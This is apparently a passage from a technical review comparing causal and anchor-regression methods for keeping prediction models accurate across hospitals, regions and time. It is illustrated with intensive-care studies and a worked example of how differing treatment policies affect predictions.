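*CAFE* (2026) describes a system that keeps the original variables and uses an approximate causal graph to build new predictors from them. On American census data, the system kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a competing system that builds predictors from correlations did worse than the original variables alone. This suggests that a rough graph can help an analyst avoid some harmful predictors. But the percentage of performance retained is of little use by itself, since a poor predictor can retain all of its performance.

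### Anchor regression in intensive care

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results with anchor regression. This method keeps all the predictors but penalises differences between the environments' average errors, with a stronger penalty for larger γ. The study combined nine databases from the United States, Europe and China, with about 400,000 patients. The outcomes included blood levels of creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail, and lactate, which can rise when tissues lack oxygen.

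Only some of the relations in intensive care records are stable across hospitals. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and this effect should be much the same in every hospital. But doctors give them to severely ill patients, so their use also predicts death, and the strength of that association depends on each hospital's policy. Anchor regression is meant to reduce a model's dependence on associations that vary between hospitals.

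Londschien and colleagues used a linear version of the method and a new version based on boosted trees, which has no comparable theoretical guarantee. They used each of six fairly similar databases in turn as the target, with the other five as sources. Three more databases served only as targets: one from a Chinese children's hospital, one containing only patients with suspected infections, and one with unusually sparse records.

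For boosted trees predicting creatinine 24 hours ahead, the penalty reduced the mean squared error by about 1% in four of the nine targets and by about 3% at the children's hospital. The linear version improved by 1% to 3% in three targets. To judge whether such gains matter, Londschien and colleagues calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model from its own data. For several targets, the penalty roughly doubled that number. The error falls slowly once a model has data on many patients, so even a 1% improvement can require a lot of additional data. But at the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the best model trained on outside data.

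These gains assume the best γ for each target, which an analyst would not know in advance. Londschien and colleagues tried to choose γ by leaving out one source database at a time. This usually selected a value between 1 (no penalty) and 4, which was reasonable for the similar databases but too low for the three unusual ones. The best γ for the linear version also depended on the ordinary penalty on large coefficients. Making that penalty ten times stronger reduced the best γ about tenfold, and Londschien and colleagues know of no theory that explains this. An analyst therefore can't set γ from the expected size of the shift alone.

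The causal explanation for the gains is also uncertain. Anchor regression requires an anchor that the system does not affect, but the penalty still helped when the anchor was diagnosis codes assigned at the end of a patient's stay. Londschien and colleagues take this as a sign that the method tolerates violations of its assumptions, but some of the improvement could also have a different cause from the one in the theory.

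If a hospital has some labelled patients of its own, it can adapt the outside model. For the linear version, Londschien and colleagues choose the coefficients β that minimise

Σ(y − xβ)² + α‖β − β_source‖²,

where the sum runs over the local patients. A large α keeps β close to the coefficients from the source databases, and cross-validation on the local patients determines its value. For boosted trees, they keep the structure of each tree and update only the numbers it predicts.

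The best strategy depends on how many local patients the hospital has. With very few, it is best to use the outside model unchanged. With more, it is best to adapt that model, and with enough, to train a new one on local data alone. For five of the six similar databases, the outside data were as useful as about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once the hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000. For creatinine and lactate at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as about 100 local patients.

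### Hospitals that treat patients differently

Teshima and colleagues acknowledge that differing treatment policies are a threat. How much harm these differences do depends on whether the records contain the information doctors act on.

Suppose U is the severity of an illness, T = aU + W is the dose of a drug, and Y = 2U − T + V is a measure of later illness. The noise terms W and V have variance 1, and a, which varies between hospitals, is how strongly doctors respond to severity. If the records include severity, the best prediction of Y is 2U − T, with a mean squared error of 1 in every hospital. A regression of Y on U and T finds this prediction. Mechanism transfer with the source equations also finds it, because the equation for Y is still correct and a change in a makes only the recovered values of W wrong.

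Now suppose that the records omit severity and that a = 1 in the source hospital. Sicker patients receive more of the drug there, and its benefit exactly offsets their greater severity. The dose does not help predict Y, so the source regression predicts the average Y for every patient. The table compares the regression's error with that of a prediction based on the drug's true effect.

| Prediction | Target doctors ignore severity (a = 0) | Same policy (a = 1) | Stronger response (a = 2) |
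|---|---|---|---|
| Source regression: the average | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| True effect of the drug: −T | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Best linear prediction from T | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The prediction from the true effect has the same error under every policy. It is more accurate than the source regression when the target doctors nearly ignore severity or respond to it much more strongly than in the table (a above about 3.7), and less accurate in between. Mechanism transfer would give the second row even if the analyst knew the drug's effect exactly, because it does not account for the dependence that hidden severity creates between the dose and the other influences on Y. Its predictions therefore lose accuracy even between hospitals with identical policies.

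Nastl and Hardt mention two hospital problems in which causal methods may still be useful. One is using hospital data to predict deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. Patients who receive intensive treatment may look safe in hospital records but would be in great danger at home. This resembles the column where a = 0, because treatment no longer depends on how severe the illness is. The other is predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system, which can affect how staff record a variable without any change in the patients.

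If an analyst knows which policies differ and can draw the causal graph, the surgery estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues can remove the prescribing mechanism from the prediction. But Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that no stable set of variables exists if the outcome's own mechanism varies. In the intensive care data, even the definition of the outcome varied. Two of the Chinese databases rarely include blood pressure, so Londschien and colleagues had to use a different rule there to record that a patient did not have circulatory failure. Magliacane and colleagues would call this a direct effect of the environment on the outcome, which their method assumes does not exist.

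### Which observational data suit each approach

The claim that mechanism transfer suits health records is doubtful for most of the data in these studies. All 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks have categorical outcomes, from which the method cannot recover the noise terms. The intensive care data include continuous outcomes, but each task has 100 to 200 predictors. Including the outcome, the nonlinear version's identification condition would require 203 source environments for 100 predictors and 403 for 200. The largest of the nine databases covers 207 hospitals, just enough for 100 predictors. But many of the predictors are yes-or-no indicators or summaries of the same measurement, such as its average, minimum and maximum, so they do not each have their own continuous noise term.

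Teshima and colleagues suggest restricting the data to hospitals with the same treatment criteria, which makes shared equations more plausible. But these hospitals may also have similar patients, and the nonlinear method learns the equations from differences between the noise distributions. If the environments are nearly identical, the method has little to learn from, and pooling the data may already work well.

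Economic data are a better match when they have a few continuous variables and many regions, as the gasoline data do. The equations still have to hold everywhere. A government that fixes the price of fuel replaces the price equation, and a country where people can easily switch to trains may have a different equation for consumption. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists generally do not expect causal relationships to be universal. In their example, smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but helped much less in California. Neither mechanism transfer nor the separating-set method allows the outcome's equation to differ between places in this way.

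The separating-set method is more tolerant of hidden confounders and of changes in treatment policy, but it assumes that no hidden variable affects both the environment and the system. In observational data, a region's wealth could violate this assumption by affecting both which hospital people attend and how healthy they are. The method is also limited to about seven variables, which would roughly suit only one of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the one about lead in children's blood. Reducing a large record to seven variables makes it more likely that the environment affects the outcome through a variable the analyst left out.

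For a hospital or government agency with a few dozen labelled local cases, the sensible starting point is a model trained on all available predictors and adapted to those cases. A causal method should have to outperform that model on local cases not used for training or tuning. For forecasts, the test cases should be the most recent ones, not a random sample of past cases.
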